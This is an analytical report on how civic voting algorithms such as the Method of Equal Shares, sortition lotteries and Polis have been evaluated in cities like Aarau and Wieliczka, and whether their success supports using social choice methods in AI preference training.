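# How the success of deployed civic algorithms has been evaluated

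## The systems, their voting rules and the claim about AI training

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of aggregation rules, the procedures that turn many people's ballots or judgments into one decision. Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet were proposing ways to count ranked ballots in the 1770s, and the field took its modern form in the mid-twentieth century. The choice of rule can decide the winner. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (Flanigan and Volić, 2026) describes an election with eleven voters and four candidates in which three well-known rules elect three different people from the same ballots. Candidate A wins under a rule that elects whoever beats every rival head to head. Candidate B wins the Borda count, which scores each candidate by how often voters rank them above the others. Candidate C wins if officials repeatedly eliminate the candidate with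 the fewest first-place votes and transfer those ballots to each voter's next choice.

For decades the field mostly produced theorems. More recently, cities, foundations and governments have used some of its methods, mainly in participatory budgeting, lotteries for citizens' assemblies and online platforms that map public opinion.

### Dividing a public budget

Participatory budgeting, which began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989, gives residents a say in how to spend part of a public budget. Residents propose projects, a smaller group refines the list, and the wider public then votes, usually by ticking several projects. Some cities instead ask voters to distribute points among the projects or select enough projects to fill the whole budget.

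Most cities count these ballots with the greedy rule. Officials sort the projects by number of votes and fund them in that order, skipping any that no longer fit the budget. The rule is easy to follow, but a large group with similar tastes can win several projects while everybody else gets nothing.

Dominik Peters, Grzegorz Pierczyński and Piotr Skowron introduced the Method of Equal Shares in 2021 as a remedy. Voters fill in the same ballot as before; only the count changes. Peters and Skowron maintain a website about the rule, where the *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* sets out these steps:

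1. Divide the budget equally among the voters, on paper. With €1 million and 100,000 voters, each holds €10.
2. Strike out every project that costs more than its supporters hold between them. Five hundred supporters with €10 each cannot buy a €10,000 project.
3. Give each remaining project an "effective vote count". A supporter who can pay an equal part of the cost counts as one vote, a supporter with half that sum counts as half a vote, and a supporter with nothing left counts as zero.
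4. Fund the project with the highest count and split its cost among its supporters as equally as possible. Those who run short pay what they have, and the others cover the gap.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when no project is affordable.

The same page works through an example with eleven voters and €1,100, so that each voter starts with €100.

| Project | Cost | Votes | Greedy rule | Equal Shares |
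|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike path | €700 | 7 | funded | funded |
| Outdoor gym | €400 | 6 | funded | |
| Park | €250 | 5 | | |
| Playground | €200 | 4 | | funded |
| Children's library | €100 | 3 | | funded |

The greedy rule spends the whole budget on the bike path and the gym. All six gym supporters had also voted for the bike path, so four of the eleven voters see none of their choices funded. Equal Shares also funds the bike path first, but the path's seven supporters pay €100 each and have nothing left. The gym's effective count drops from six to zero and the park's from five to two. The four playground supporters then pay €50 each, and three of them fund the library from what they have left. Every voter sees at least one of their choices funded, and €100 is left unspent.

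Whether this outcome is better depends on the measure. Equal Shares leaves no excluded voters (those who voted for no funded project), while the greedy rule leaves four. Equal Shares also satisfies slightly more votes, 14 against 13. But the total money going to projects each voter supported, summed over all voters, is higher under the greedy rule, at €7,300 against €6,000.

More than one version of the rule is called Equal Shares. A project's price per supporter is the largest sum that any supporter must pay for it, and its effective vote count is its cost divided by that price. The bike path costs €700 at €100 per supporter, so its count is seven. Flanigan and Volić describe a version that ignores this count and always buys the project with the lowest price per supporter. On the eleven ballots above, that version funds the library first, at €33.33 each. It never funds the bike path, at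 €100 each, because by then the path's supporters have spent some of their money on something cheaper. Both versions come with a mathematical guarantee that sufficiently large and like-minded groups receive a fair portion of the outcome. But the most popular project wins under only one of them, so what a city gains from the rule will depend partly on which version it runs.

Unspent money is a bigger practical matter. A voter who backs a single hopeless project holds a share that the rule can never use. In simulations with ballots from Warsaw, according to *Completion of the Method of Equal Shares*, the basic rule spends 60 to 70 percent of the budget. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024) gives a lower average for real elections, just 45 percent. Cities want to spend nearly all of it, so they add a completion step. The standard one pretends that the budget is larger than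 it is: officials raise each voter's share from, say, 100 to 101 to 102, recount each time, and stop when no further project fits or when the next increase would break the real budget. (In the example above there is nothing to complete, since €100 buys neither of the losing projects.)

Completion makes the rule less fair. If shares have to rise a long way, some voters spend a great deal of the invented money while others leave theirs unspent, and influence is no longer equal. Longer ballots reduce the problem. When the Warsaw simulation kept only ballots with at least eight projects, the basic rule spent more than 90 percent of the budget. A city can also carry the leftover money into the next year or fund the runners-up by vote count, though the second option gives up some of the fairness the rule was meant to provide. Because an average of 45 percent of the budget is spent before completion,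 any evaluation of Equal Shares in practice also evaluates the completion step.

### Drawing an assembly and mapping opinion

A citizens' assembly is a small group of residents who study a public question, discuss it and write recommendations. Organisers usually choose the members by lottery, a method called sortition, with quotas for age, gender and similar traits. An Irish assembly recommended repealing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum.

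People who accept an invitation tend to be older and more educated than the population, so a plain lottery among them would tend to produce an unrepresentative panel. Organisers therefore invite a large random sample, collect the volunteers and draw the panel from that pool, subject to the quotas. This makes the volunteers' chances unequal. Suppose a panel needs ten graduates and ten non-graduates, and the pool holds eighty graduates and twenty non-graduates. Each graduate then has on average a one in eight chance of a seat, and each non-graduate one in two. No algorithm can remove this difference and still meet the quotas. When many quotas overlap, finding even one panel that meets them all is computationally hard, and a poorly designed method can leave some volunteers with almost no chance of a seat. Sortition algorithms construct a lottery over complete panels and adjust the odds until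 the volunteers' chances of being drawn, called selection probabilities, are as equal as the quotas allow.

On Polis, an open-source platform that dates from 2012, participants write short statements about an issue and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements by others. Its makers at the Computational Democracy Project point out that people's votes are useful even if they don't vote on every statement. The software places people with similar voting records near each other on a two-dimensional map and sorts them into opinion groups. It then identifies common ground using a score called "group-aware consensus". For each statement, it estimates the probability that a member of each group agrees and multiplies the probabilities together (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

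Multiplying gives a small group a good deal of weight. If one opinion group has 700 people and another has 300, a statement that 99 percent of the large group and 50 percent of the small one accept has 84 percent support overall and a consensus score of about 0.50. A statement that 80 percent of each group accept has less support overall but ranks higher, with a score of 0.64. Polis ranks statements but doesn't fund projects or fill seats, so somebody else decides what to do with the ranking.

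### From civic voting to model training

Developers of language models also face an aggregation problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the standard process, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes it, people look at two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. The wider the gap between two scores, the more likely people should be to prefer the higher-scoring response. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. If people disagree because their values differ, their preferences still have to be combined into a single score for each response, so the fitting procedure becomes an aggregation rule even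 if nobody chose it as one. Halpern and colleagues show that in an idealised case, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to score every response separately, the scores rank responses by their Borda count.

If RLHF already contains a voting rule, it is natural to ask whether a better one exists and to look at places that have tried alternatives. This report tests the claim that success in civic use is a reason to use social choice methods in AI training.

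Few people state the claim so directly. More often they cite civic use as a credential. In 2023 Anthropic used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for its chatbot. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) introduces Polis as a platform used by governments, academics and citizens around the world. Huang and colleagues then turned the statements with the highest consensus scores from this process into principles for training a model. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI*, a call for grant proposals, names civic participation projects among its inspirations. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points to research on selecting citizens' assemblies as a guide to choosing who gives feedback.

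*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues for social choice in AI on conceptual grounds, without relying on evidence from cities. It states that it presents no empirical studies of stakeholder involvement, and it observes that developers rarely use social choice mechanisms in RLHF. Its argument doesn't depend on civic algorithms having succeeded, and their success would support it only if someone explained why a rule that suits public projects such as park benches and bike paths should also suit a reward model.

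### How much evaluation exists

Niclas Boehmer and Martin Lackner, who co-wrote that paper, were also among ten researchers who assessed the state of their field in February 2026. Baumeister, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Social Choice*, write that studies which develop, deploy and evaluate mechanisms in real settings "remain the exception rather than the norm". They exclude school admissions and kidney exchange from this claim, because practical problems have driven research in those areas for much longer. They also list both the greedy rule and RLHF as flawed defaults. They argue that the greedy rule is provably suboptimal in both fairness and efficiency, and that RLHF inherits the weaknesses of the Borda count, including manipulation through near-copies of an option.

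They offer three success stories. The first is Equal Shares, which a few cities adopted to deal with specific problems with the greedy rule, such as a well-organised group capturing much of the budget. It was first used in Wieliczka, a small Polish city near Kraków where the researchers had personal contacts, and even there only in an experimental vote on ecological projects. Other places became more willing to try it after that. The second is Panelot, a free platform for selecting members of citizens' assemblies by lot. Baumeister and colleagues say organisers have used it "on several occasions"; Flanigan and Volić count 1,071 assemblies drawn with it in 2024 and 2025. The third is Polkadot, a blockchain, or shared digital ledger, that uses a voting rule to elect the operators who validate its transactions. Its designers needed a rule that would run at scale, let outsiders verify the result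 and keep any group from gaining too many seats.

The paper treats these cases as successes because someone put a method from the academic literature into practice. It reports no outcome figures for any of them. That is reasonable in a call for more applied research, but it falls short of the paper's own proposed standard. Under the heading of empirical assessment, Baumeister and colleagues ask researchers to test mechanisms in realistic settings, choose meaningful measures and explain them, and compare the results with baseline methods, including the status quo. They accept that a meaningful measure may differ from the properties theorists value, or even contradict them. They also want researchers to document design decisions and lessons learned, and to make the work reproducible where contracts and circumstances permit.

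### Four questions for each study

The proposed criteria supply two of the questions to ask about any study of these systems. One is what the researchers compared. Turnout figures from a city that uses Equal Shares don't provide a comparison on their own. Recounting the same ballots under a different aggregation rule does compare two outcomes, and the best-known results from Wieliczka and from Aarau in Switzerland come from such recounts. However, a recount holds the votes fixed, and people might have voted differently if they had known a different rule was in force.

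The winner in the eleven-voter example depends on whether success is measured by excluded voters or by money. Equal Shares was designed to spread influence, so a good result on excluded voters confirms that the rule works as intended. Finding out whether residents are happier with the result, or whether the city is better served, requires separate data.

Each study also includes only some people's views or data. Budget ballots come from people who chose to vote, and assembly members are people who accepted an invitation. Huang and colleagues balanced their American sample by age, gender, income and geography, but they screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI and could not balance by race because the survey company did not track it. Cities also choose whether to take part. The Equal Shares team started in a friendly town, which is a sensible way to get a new rule adopted,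 but it means that the earliest evidence comes from places already inclined to make the rule work.

Finally, evaluators in this field have very often helped to design the system they evaluate, though Baumeister and colleagues do not include independence among their criteria. Peters and Skowron helped to invent the rule that their website explains and recommends. Bailey Flanigan helped to design the sortition algorithm whose uptake Flanigan and Volić report. In Winterthur, Switzerland, 38 residents used an extended version of Equal Shares in 2025 to divide CHF 378,901 among 43 cultural projects. *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025), the study of that process, was written by a researcher who developed the extension and an employee of the foundation that provided the money. None of this makes the figures wrong. Designers are often the only people with access to the data, and where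 they publish the ballots, as Equal Shares researchers have done for hundreds of elections, anyone can check the arithmetic. Outsiders have a harder time checking earlier choices, such as which cities to study and which measure to report.

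## Adoption, turnout and completed projects

The simplest argument for a civic algorithm is that officials adopted it, people took part and something got built. For Equal Shares, the best-documented case is Aarau, a Swiss town of about 22,000 people, because there are two accounts of what happened there. In *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods*, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) evaluate a process they designed with the city. *Stadtidee* (Odermatt, Good and Najdl, 2025) is the city administration's own account and lists the cost and status of every winning project.

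### Aarau's City Idea

In 2023 Aarau let the public decide how to spend CHF 50,000. This was the city's first participatory budget, and it was also a research project with the universities of Fribourg and Leeds and ETH Zurich. Over five weeks in February and March, people proposed 161 ideas online, exceeding the city's target of 100. Seven city employees checked which ideas were feasible, and the proposers met at an "ideas exchange" to improve or combine their plans. Proposers merged or withdrew some ideas, the city rejected others as unworkable, and 33 projects reached the ballot.

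Voting ran online for two weeks in June. Each voter distributed ten points among at least three projects, and the organisers counted the points with Equal Shares. Anyone with a valid Swiss social security number could vote, wherever they lived. Of the 1,703 people who voted, 1,330 were from Aarau. Seventeen projects won, whereas the greedy rule would have funded seven.

The city had hoped for 5,000 voters and got 1,703, about a third of that. Pournaras and colleagues mention the target for ideas, which Aarau beat, but leave the voter target out of their discussion of participation. They call 1,703 a significant number for a town with 14,310 residents entitled to vote, though they concede that official elections and referendums draw more. The comparison with 14,310 is also loose, because foreigners, older teenagers and people from outside the town could take part in this vote too.

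The people who proposed the winning ideas were responsible for carrying them out, with help from the city, and had until the end of 2024. Adding up the project list in the city's report gives this picture:

| Status in December 2024 | Projects | Money requested | Money spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 9 | CHF 30,000 | CHF 28,757 |
| Extended into 2025 | 5 | CHF 10,800 | not yet settled |
| Abandoned | 3 | CHF 8,600 | CHF 505 |

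The largest completed project was a series of summer film nights at the public swimming pool. The five projects classed as "extended" were in quite different situations. Two had taken place in 2024, one in bad weather and the other short of staff, and their organisers planned to continue in 2025. Another, a public herb garden, still had no plants. The three abandoned projects were a hedge, a set of public bicycle pumps and a community field. No suitable site was found for the field, and the hedge and pumps proved unworkable and too expensive, though the city planned to install pumps itself.

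Whether a winning project gets built depends on land, permits, money, the energy of a few volunteers and how carefully the city checked the idea before putting it on the ballot. It depends little on how the votes were counted. Odermatt and colleagues similarly conclude that next time the city should settle land ownership, maintenance and technical feasibility before the vote.

Pournaras and colleagues read the delivery record more favourably. They argue that funding more projects did not reduce people's capacity to carry them out, and they point out that two of the three abandoned projects would also have won under the greedy rule. That is a fair reason not to blame Equal Shares for the failures, but the same reasoning applies to crediting it with the nine completions, since the greedy rule would probably have funded some of those too. Comparing the rules would also require knowing how the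 greedy rule's other winners would have fared. One of them, "Wild bees' paradise", would have taken 40 percent of the budget and was not funded under Equal Shares. A rule that favours many small projects may make delivery easier or harder, but seventeen projects chosen by a single rule are not enough to tell which.

By January 2025 Aarau had also spent about CHF 59,000 on outside support, communication and events, twice the CHF 29,262 that had gone to projects, and that excludes staff time. Most of this spending came from running a participatory budget for the first time. Odermatt and colleagues say the research added considerably to the workload, with weekly meetings, several online platforms and two large surveys. They also found the counting rule hard to explain, so some of the effort was due to Equal Shares, but the accounts don't list it separately.

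### Turnout in Aarau and Zurich

Pournaras and colleagues say turnout was 17 times higher in Aarau than in Zurich, and they count this as evidence that Aarau's approach worked better. Zurich, 38 km away, ran its own City Idea in 2021 and counted the votes with the greedy rule. It attracted 1,804 voters from a population of 423,193, about as many voters as Aarau.

By their own population figures, Aarau's 1,703 voters equal 7.7 percent of its residents and Zurich's 1,804 equal 0.43 percent, which makes the ratio about 18. But the Aarau total includes 373 people from elsewhere. With only the 1,330 local voters, turnout falls to 6.0 percent and the ratio to about 14. (If some of Zurich's voters were also outsiders, the true ratio is higher than that.)

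The counting rule is only one of many possible explanations for the fourteenfold difference. Pournaras and colleagues think Zurich had some advantages, including its larger population and its budget of around CHF 540,000. But a larger population doesn't make each resident more likely to vote, and Zurich's budget was smaller per resident, at CHF 1.28 against CHF 2.27 in Aarau. A boules pitch costing a few thousand francs is also more likely to affect any given resident of Aarau than of Zurich, which has nineteen times as many people.

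The votes took place two years apart, and Zurich's was held during the Covid-19 pandemic. Zurich also split the city into four areas and ran a separate budget in each. Aarau advertised heavily. It sent flyers to all households twice, put up posters, ran street stalls and cargo-bike tours, and enlisted neighbourhood associations. The media published 17 reports on the vote. Before voting began, the council also sent invitations to the researchers' first survey, which 3,592 people answered, more than twice as many as later voted. The evaluation therefore probably helped to publicise the process.

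Equal Shares could in principle raise turnout if people whose favourite projects usually lose decide that voting is now worthwhile. But they would have to know about the rule beforehand and believe that it would help them. Aarau's voters mainly said they took part because they were interested in a new form of participation, wanted a say over the budget or felt a civic duty.

Pournaras and colleagues also credit the rule with changing what people propose. Under Equal Shares a cheap project needs fewer supporters, and according to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, a page on the rule's own website, the city stressed this to proposers and voters. The average project on Aarau's ballot cost 14 percent of the budget, roughly half the average share in 345 earlier participatory budgets that used the greedy rule. This effect is more plausible than the one on turnout, because the organisers told people about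 the incentive in advance. But in Zurich, which used the greedy rule, the average project cost only 6.6 percent of the budget. That figure must refer to each area's budget, since Zurich capped projects at CHF 10,000, under 2 percent of the total. Zurich funded 61 of its 135 projects, or 45 percent, compared with 52 percent in Aarau, so capping project costs can do much to help a city fund many small projects, even under the greedy rule.

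Comparing turnout in one town before and after it changes its rule is a better test of the rule's effect than comparing two different towns. Świecie, a Polish municipality of 32,800 people, switched its participatory budget to Equal Shares in September 2023. According to *Świecie 2023*, another page on the rule's website, 2,553 people cast valid votes, which is 7.8 percent of the population and almost the same as Aarau's overall figure. A comparison with Świecie's turnout in earlier years would hold the town constant, but not the ballot instructions, which Świecie changed at the same time.

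### vTaiwan and the 80 percent figure

Polis only ranks statements, so its supporters point to a different kind of success, usually vTaiwan. After protesters in Taiwan's Sunflower Movement occupied government buildings in 2014 over a trade agreement with China, the government invited activists to create a platform for communicating with young people. According to MIT Technology Review, the civic technology community g0v built vTaiwan in 2015 and continued to run it. Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, credits the participation tools that grew out of this cooperation with substantially increasing citizens' influence on policy.

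Accounts of vTaiwan often repeat the claim that 80 percent of its consultations led to government action. Democracy Technologies, a website about digital participation, traces the figure to vTaiwan's site. By the programme's own count, people discussed 26 issues on the platform between 2015 and 2018, and 80 percent of these issues, or about 21, led to "decisive government action".

Much depends on what counts as decisive action. The vTaiwan process began with an online conversation on Polis, followed by a broadcast public meeting with scholars and officials, and then a meeting of the parties most affected. At the end, the government agreed either to act on the points of consensus or to answer them point by point. A new law would clearly qualify as decisive action, but an amended draft or a published refusal might or might not.

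The choice of issues matters even more. Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation, reports that vTaiwan normally needed government buy-in before it would support a case, which usually meant that part of the government sponsored the issue or generally approved of acting on it. The 26 issues therefore largely exclude those that officials preferred to leave alone, so we should expect a high rate of action on the rest. This was a sensible way to run the programme, since volunteers have limited time and a consultation that no ministry wants will probably achieve little. But it means that the 80 percent figure measures follow-through on topics where officials were already willing to act, not how often public opinion gathered through Polis pushed a reluctant government to act.

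Even where a consultation changed policy, the meetings may have mattered more than the software. Nobody ran the same consultation with a plain list of the most popular statements instead of Polis's map of opinion groups. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, observes that there are many case studies of real deployments of such platforms but very few studies of which algorithms they should use.

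*vTaiwan*, the Computational Democracy Project's case study, gives the programme's size as more than 200,000. Democracy Technologies reports that vTaiwan's mailing list had 200,000 people by 2020, but people on a mailing list have not necessarily voted on statements. The case study also describes vTaiwan as ongoing and as the longest-running national deployment of Polis. However, the 80 percent figure stops in 2018, and the share of results that ministries act on may have changed since then, so it shouldn't be used as a success rate for vTaiwan today.

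### The spread of Equal Shares

*Election Results*, on the Equal Shares website, lists three elections, all from 2023: Wieliczka in April, Aarau in June and Świecie in September. A longer list published in April 2025 by the University of Warsaw, where Skowron works, adds Winterthur, the Dutch city of Assen and the Polish county of Pruszków (Powiat Pruszkowski), which has written Equal Shares into its regulations, *Opis sposobu wyboru projektów do realizacji w ramach Budżetu Inicjatyw Społecznych*. The city of Pruszków then adopted the method for a budget of about PLN 2.2 million. The university says this was the first time a Polish authority had chosen the method for an entire participatory budget. That is hard to reconcile with Świecie, which had apparently used it to allocate its whole budget of PLN 1.07 million in 2023.

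Adoption has grown from a small base. By the university's count, 320 Polish municipalities were running participatory budgets at the end of 2022, and Wieliczka, Świecie and Pruszków make up about 1 percent of them.

The places on these lists have also adopted different versions of the rule. In Wieliczka, half the voters chose only one project, and the rule often could not use their votes. Świecie responded by requiring at least three choices. It also excluded, before the count, any project whose share of voter support was less than a third of its share of the budget. One project that cost 48.2 percent of the budget needed support from 16.1 percent of voters, and was excluded because it had only 14.7 percent. Aarau used points instead of ticks, and the version that Yang and Scheurer describe in Winterthur combined individual points with assessments by small groups. If residents in one of these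 places are pleased with the outcome, the reason may be a local addition rather than the rule itself.

Skowron told the university that Pruszków county's results were so positive that the city decided to follow. A neighbour that has seen the rule in use can judge it better than a council that has only seen a presentation, but Skowron helped to invent the rule, and he doesn't say what went well. The university's article is promotional. It says there are practically no arguments against introducing Equal Shares everywhere and that doing so involves no extra cost, but Aarau's staff had trouble explaining the rule, and Świecie had to revise the ballot after Wieliczka's experience.

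Repeat use would be stronger evidence of success than first use, because officials would be choosing the rule again after hearing the complaints, but there is little evidence of it. Pournaras and colleagues write that there are plans to repeat the process in Aarau, and Odermatt and colleagues discuss what to change in a future round. Pournaras (2025), in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*, cites Świecie, Assen and Winterthur as "follow up" evidence, but these are later uses in other places, not a second round in Aarau. The university's list doesn't show whether Wieliczka, Świecie or Assen used the rule again or went back to the greedy rule, so it doesn't distinguish a town that tried Equal Shares once and dropped it from one that has used it every year since.

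## Counting the same ballots under a different rule

The turnout comparison between Aarau and Zurich is hard to interpret because the two votes differed in many ways besides the counting rule. A recount avoids this problem because the voters, projects and budget stay the same. Researchers take the ballots from a city that used Equal Shares, work out what the greedy rule would have funded, and compare the two lists of winners. This is the most common way of evaluating Equal Shares, and researchers have done it for Wieliczka, Aarau and Świecie, the three elections listed in *Election Results*.

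Recounting the ballots is mechanical, but it is harder to decide which list of winners is better. Researchers have used at least five measures to compare the lists.

### How to score a list of winners

The simplest measure is the share of voters who voted for no funded project, which *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* calls the exclusion ratio. The ratio counts all other voters the same, whether one small project they voted for was funded or ten large ones were.

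Researchers can also calculate the average number of funded projects that each voter chose. A €500 bench counts as much as a €50,000 playground, so a rule can score well by funding many cheap projects with reasonable support.

Another measure is the total cost of the winning projects a voter approved, which is €50,500 for a voter who chose both the bench and the playground. This measure favours the greedy rule because every euro spent on a project counts once for each of its supporters. The total is therefore highest when the money goes to the projects with the most supporters, and the greedy rule funds projects in that order. *Higher and more equal voter satisfaction*, a page of Warsaw simulations on the Equal Shares website, acknowledges this and reports that Equal Shares does slightly worse on money. It also states that any other outcome must be worse than the greedy one, which slightly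 overstates the case, because a popular project that takes just over half the budget can block a slightly less popular one that would have used all of it. The greedy rule will still usually come close to the maximum.

Pournaras and colleagues use a representation score, the share of a voter's approvals or points that went to winning projects, averaged over all voters. A voter who ticks four projects, one of which wins, scores 25 percent. If they had ticked only the winner, they would score 100 percent, even though the city would have built the same projects. This makes it risky to compare scores between cities with different ballots.

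Geographic spread measures which districts got a project, or how far residents live from the nearest one. Of the five measures, only this one takes any account of people who didn't vote.

### A worked example

Ten voters share a budget of 100, and there are five projects on the ballot.

| Project | Cost | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | voters 1 to 6 |
| Q | 40 | voters 1 to 5 |
| R | 20 | voters 7 to 10 |
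| S | 20 | voters 7 to 10 |
| T | 20 | voter 6 |

The greedy rule funds P, with six votes, and then Q, with five, which uses up the budget. Voters 7 to 10 get nothing, although they make up 40 percent of the electorate and all support the same two cheap projects.

Equal Shares gives each voter 10. One version of the rule always buys the project with the lowest price per supporter. It first buys R and S, which each cost the same four supporters 5 apiece, so voters 7 to 10 have spent everything. It then buys Q, which costs its five supporters 8 each. P's six supporters can't afford it with the 20 they have left between them, and T's only supporter, voter 6, has just half its price. The rule stops after spending 80. If officials spend the remaining 20 by vote count, the money goes to T, because P is still too expensive.

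Wieliczka used the version that picks the project with the highest effective vote count. That version funds P first, because each of P's six supporters can pay 10. It then funds R and S, and no money is left over.

| | Greedy rule | Equal Shares, lowest price first | Equal Shares, highest effective vote count first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | P, Q | Q, R, S, T | P, R, S |
| Excluded voters | 40% | 0% | 0% |
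| Approved winners per voter | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Representation score | 55% | 70% | 70% |
| Money spent on a voter's approved projects | 56 | 38 | 52 |

Both versions of Equal Shares do better than the greedy rule on the first three measures but worse on money, by about a third in the lowest-price version but only 7 percent in the other. If voters 7 to 10 all live in the same district, Equal Shares probably does better on geographic spread as well.

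The choice of measure depends partly on whether a project that costs ten times as much is worth ten times as much to its supporters. If it is, money is the better measure. If a park costs a hundred times as much as a bench and is worth more, but not a hundred times more, the best measure lies somewhere between the money total and a plain count of projects. Comparing averages also ignores how evenly the spending is distributed among voters. Under the greedy rule, five voters see 100 spent on their projects, one sees 60 and four see nothing. When Equal Shares funds P, R and S, six voters see 60 and four see 40. The greedy average is slightly higher, but many people would still choose the Equal Shares outcome.

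A city could instead count the voters who do better under each rule. In the example, voters 1 to 5 get two of their projects under the greedy rule and only one under either version of Equal Shares. Voters 7 to 10 get none under the greedy rule and two under Equal Shares, and voter 6 gets one either way. The greedy rule is therefore better for five voters and Equal Shares for four.

Wieliczka and Świecie both included a check of this kind, called a "comparison step", in their rules. In the version that *Bounded Overspending* describes, the city calculates both outcomes and may adopt the greedy one if the ballots indicate that more voters prefer it. In the example, a city that adopted the greedy outcome would fund P and Q, and four out of ten people would get nothing. Where a city has used such a step, a finding that more voters prefer the Equal Shares outcome is not evidence for the rule,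 because the city would have discarded any other result.

### Wieliczka

In April 2023, 6,586 residents of Wieliczka voted on 64 environmental projects, with a budget of PLN 1 million. On the day of the vote, Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues published a recount in *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (2023). Their team of six included all three inventors of the rule.

| | Equal Shares | Greedy rule |
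|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 30 | 23 |
| Excluded voters | 18% | 28% |
| Approved winners per voter | 1.61 | 1.47 |
| Representation score | 71% | 61% |
| Longest distance from a resident to a funded project | 3.4 km | 6.1 km |
| Money spent on a voter's approved projects | PLN 64,050 | PLN 70,150 |

The representation scores come from Pournaras and colleagues, and most of the other figures from Flis and colleagues, who report an improvement on every measure they discuss. They write that "the amount each voter decided" varied less from voter to voter under Equal Shares, with a standard deviation 18 percent lower, but they don't give the average amount. It works out to about 9 percent lower under Equal Shares, based on the cost and votes listed for every project in the detailed count, *Wieliczka Zielony Milion 2023* (2023).

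Nineteen projects, which cost PLN 743,000 in total, won under both rules. With the remaining quarter of the budget, Equal Shares funded eleven projects with 2,414 votes between them, while the greedy rule would have funded four with 1,453 votes. Flis and colleagues report that the greedy rule would also have left the southern part of the municipality without any projects.

The gain in approved winners depends heavily on a few very cheap projects. Three of the eleven (a flower meadow, a container for collecting plastic bottle caps and some planters) together cost PLN 7,260 and received 641 votes. The greedy rule would not have funded them because only PLN 1,003 was left when it reached them. The last project it would have funded was a PLN 32,210 "green corner" in the market square, which received 289 votes. If that project had not been on the ballot, the greedy rule would have funded the three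 cheap projects and one more instead, and its average would have been 1.57 approved winners per voter, closing about two-thirds of the gap with Equal Shares.

The fall in excluded voters is more impressive. Ten percentage points is about 660 people who would otherwise have had none of their chosen projects funded. The half of Wieliczka's voters who chose only one project gained the most, even though such ballots are awkward for Equal Shares. Among people who chose two or more projects, 9 percent were excluded instead of 15. The published percentages imply that about 27 percent of single-choice voters were excluded instead of 41. Someone who votes for one small local project can put their full share towards it, and a small project doesn't need many supporters under Equal Shares.

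### Who lost in Wieliczka

The six projects with the most votes all won. The seventh, a PLN 100,000 nature trail in the village of Pawlikowice, had 496 votes and lost, though the greedy rule would have funded it. (Pournaras and colleagues describe the second most popular project as the loser, which doesn't match the published vote totals.) The sixth project, a green area that cost the same as the trail, had 500 votes. Forty-three percent of the trail's supporters had also voted for the green area, and together they contributed PLN 40,000 to it. After paying for the green area and five other popular projects, the trail's supporters had PLN 93,900 left, which was not enough to fund the trail.

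This is fair under the rule, since many of those supporters had already got something they wanted. It may not feel fair to the other 57 percent, who saw a project with 101 votes win while theirs lost. The Wieliczka page has answers to questions about such cases, but none of the five measures includes the effort of explaining them.

Another losing project, a "green lesson" in Mietniów, came even closer. It cost PLN 50,000, and its supporters had PLN 49,998 left. The completion step probably explains why the gap was so small. Officials raised each voter's share from about PLN 151 to about PLN 313 and stopped there because one more złoty each would have pushed the total over the budget, very likely by funding the green lesson.

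*Completion of the Method of Equal Shares* describes a large increase in voters' shares as a bad sign. In Wieliczka the shares doubled to a total of about PLN 2.06 million on paper, for a budget of PLN 1 million, and more than half of that total went unspent. Equal Shares did improve on the greedy rule, but in a version where voters' influence was quite unequal.

### Świecie and Aarau

In Świecie, Equal Shares funded 17 of the 22 projects on the ballot, and the greedy rule would have funded nine. Pournaras and colleagues report a representation score of 80 percent under Equal Shares and 61 percent under the greedy rule. This is the larger of the two gaps in the Polish elections.

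If people had voted at random, their ballots would have scored 77 percent on average with the 17 of 22 projects funded under Equal Shares, and 41 percent with the nine funded under the greedy rule. The actual Equal Shares score is barely above its random figure, while the greedy score is 20 points above its own. This doesn't make the greedy outcome better, because voters had more of their choices funded under Equal Shares. But it suggests that the gap between the rules came from funding more projects rather than from picking the ones people liked best. In Wieliczka, random ballots would have scored 47 percent and 36 percent under the two rules, a gap of 11 points, and the actual gap was 10.

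Świecie's support threshold excluded one very expensive project before the count. Anyone repeating the recount has to decide whether to apply the threshold under the greedy rule too. If they don't, and the greedy rule funds the project, it takes almost half the money and the number of winners falls sharply. Some of the difference between 17 and nine would then be due to the threshold, which a city could just as easily combine with the greedy rule.

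Aarau's recount showed the largest difference, with 17 winners under Equal Shares and seven under the greedy rule. Voters there distributed points, so the greedy rule funds projects in order of points. The third most popular project lost under Equal Shares. According to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, most of the winners had many points for their cost, so Equal Shares mostly chose cheaper projects. In the list published by Odermatt and colleagues, the requested budgets of the 17 winners averaged about CHF 2,900, while seven projects sharing the same CHF 50,000 could average more than CHF 7,000.

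Equal Shares also funded projects in every district of Aarau. The greedy rule would have funded only projects in the central district and projects for the city as a whole. The outer districts would have lost less than this suggests, because their residents can use city-wide projects too. A map that shows only local projects will tend to make whichever rule funds more small ones look better.

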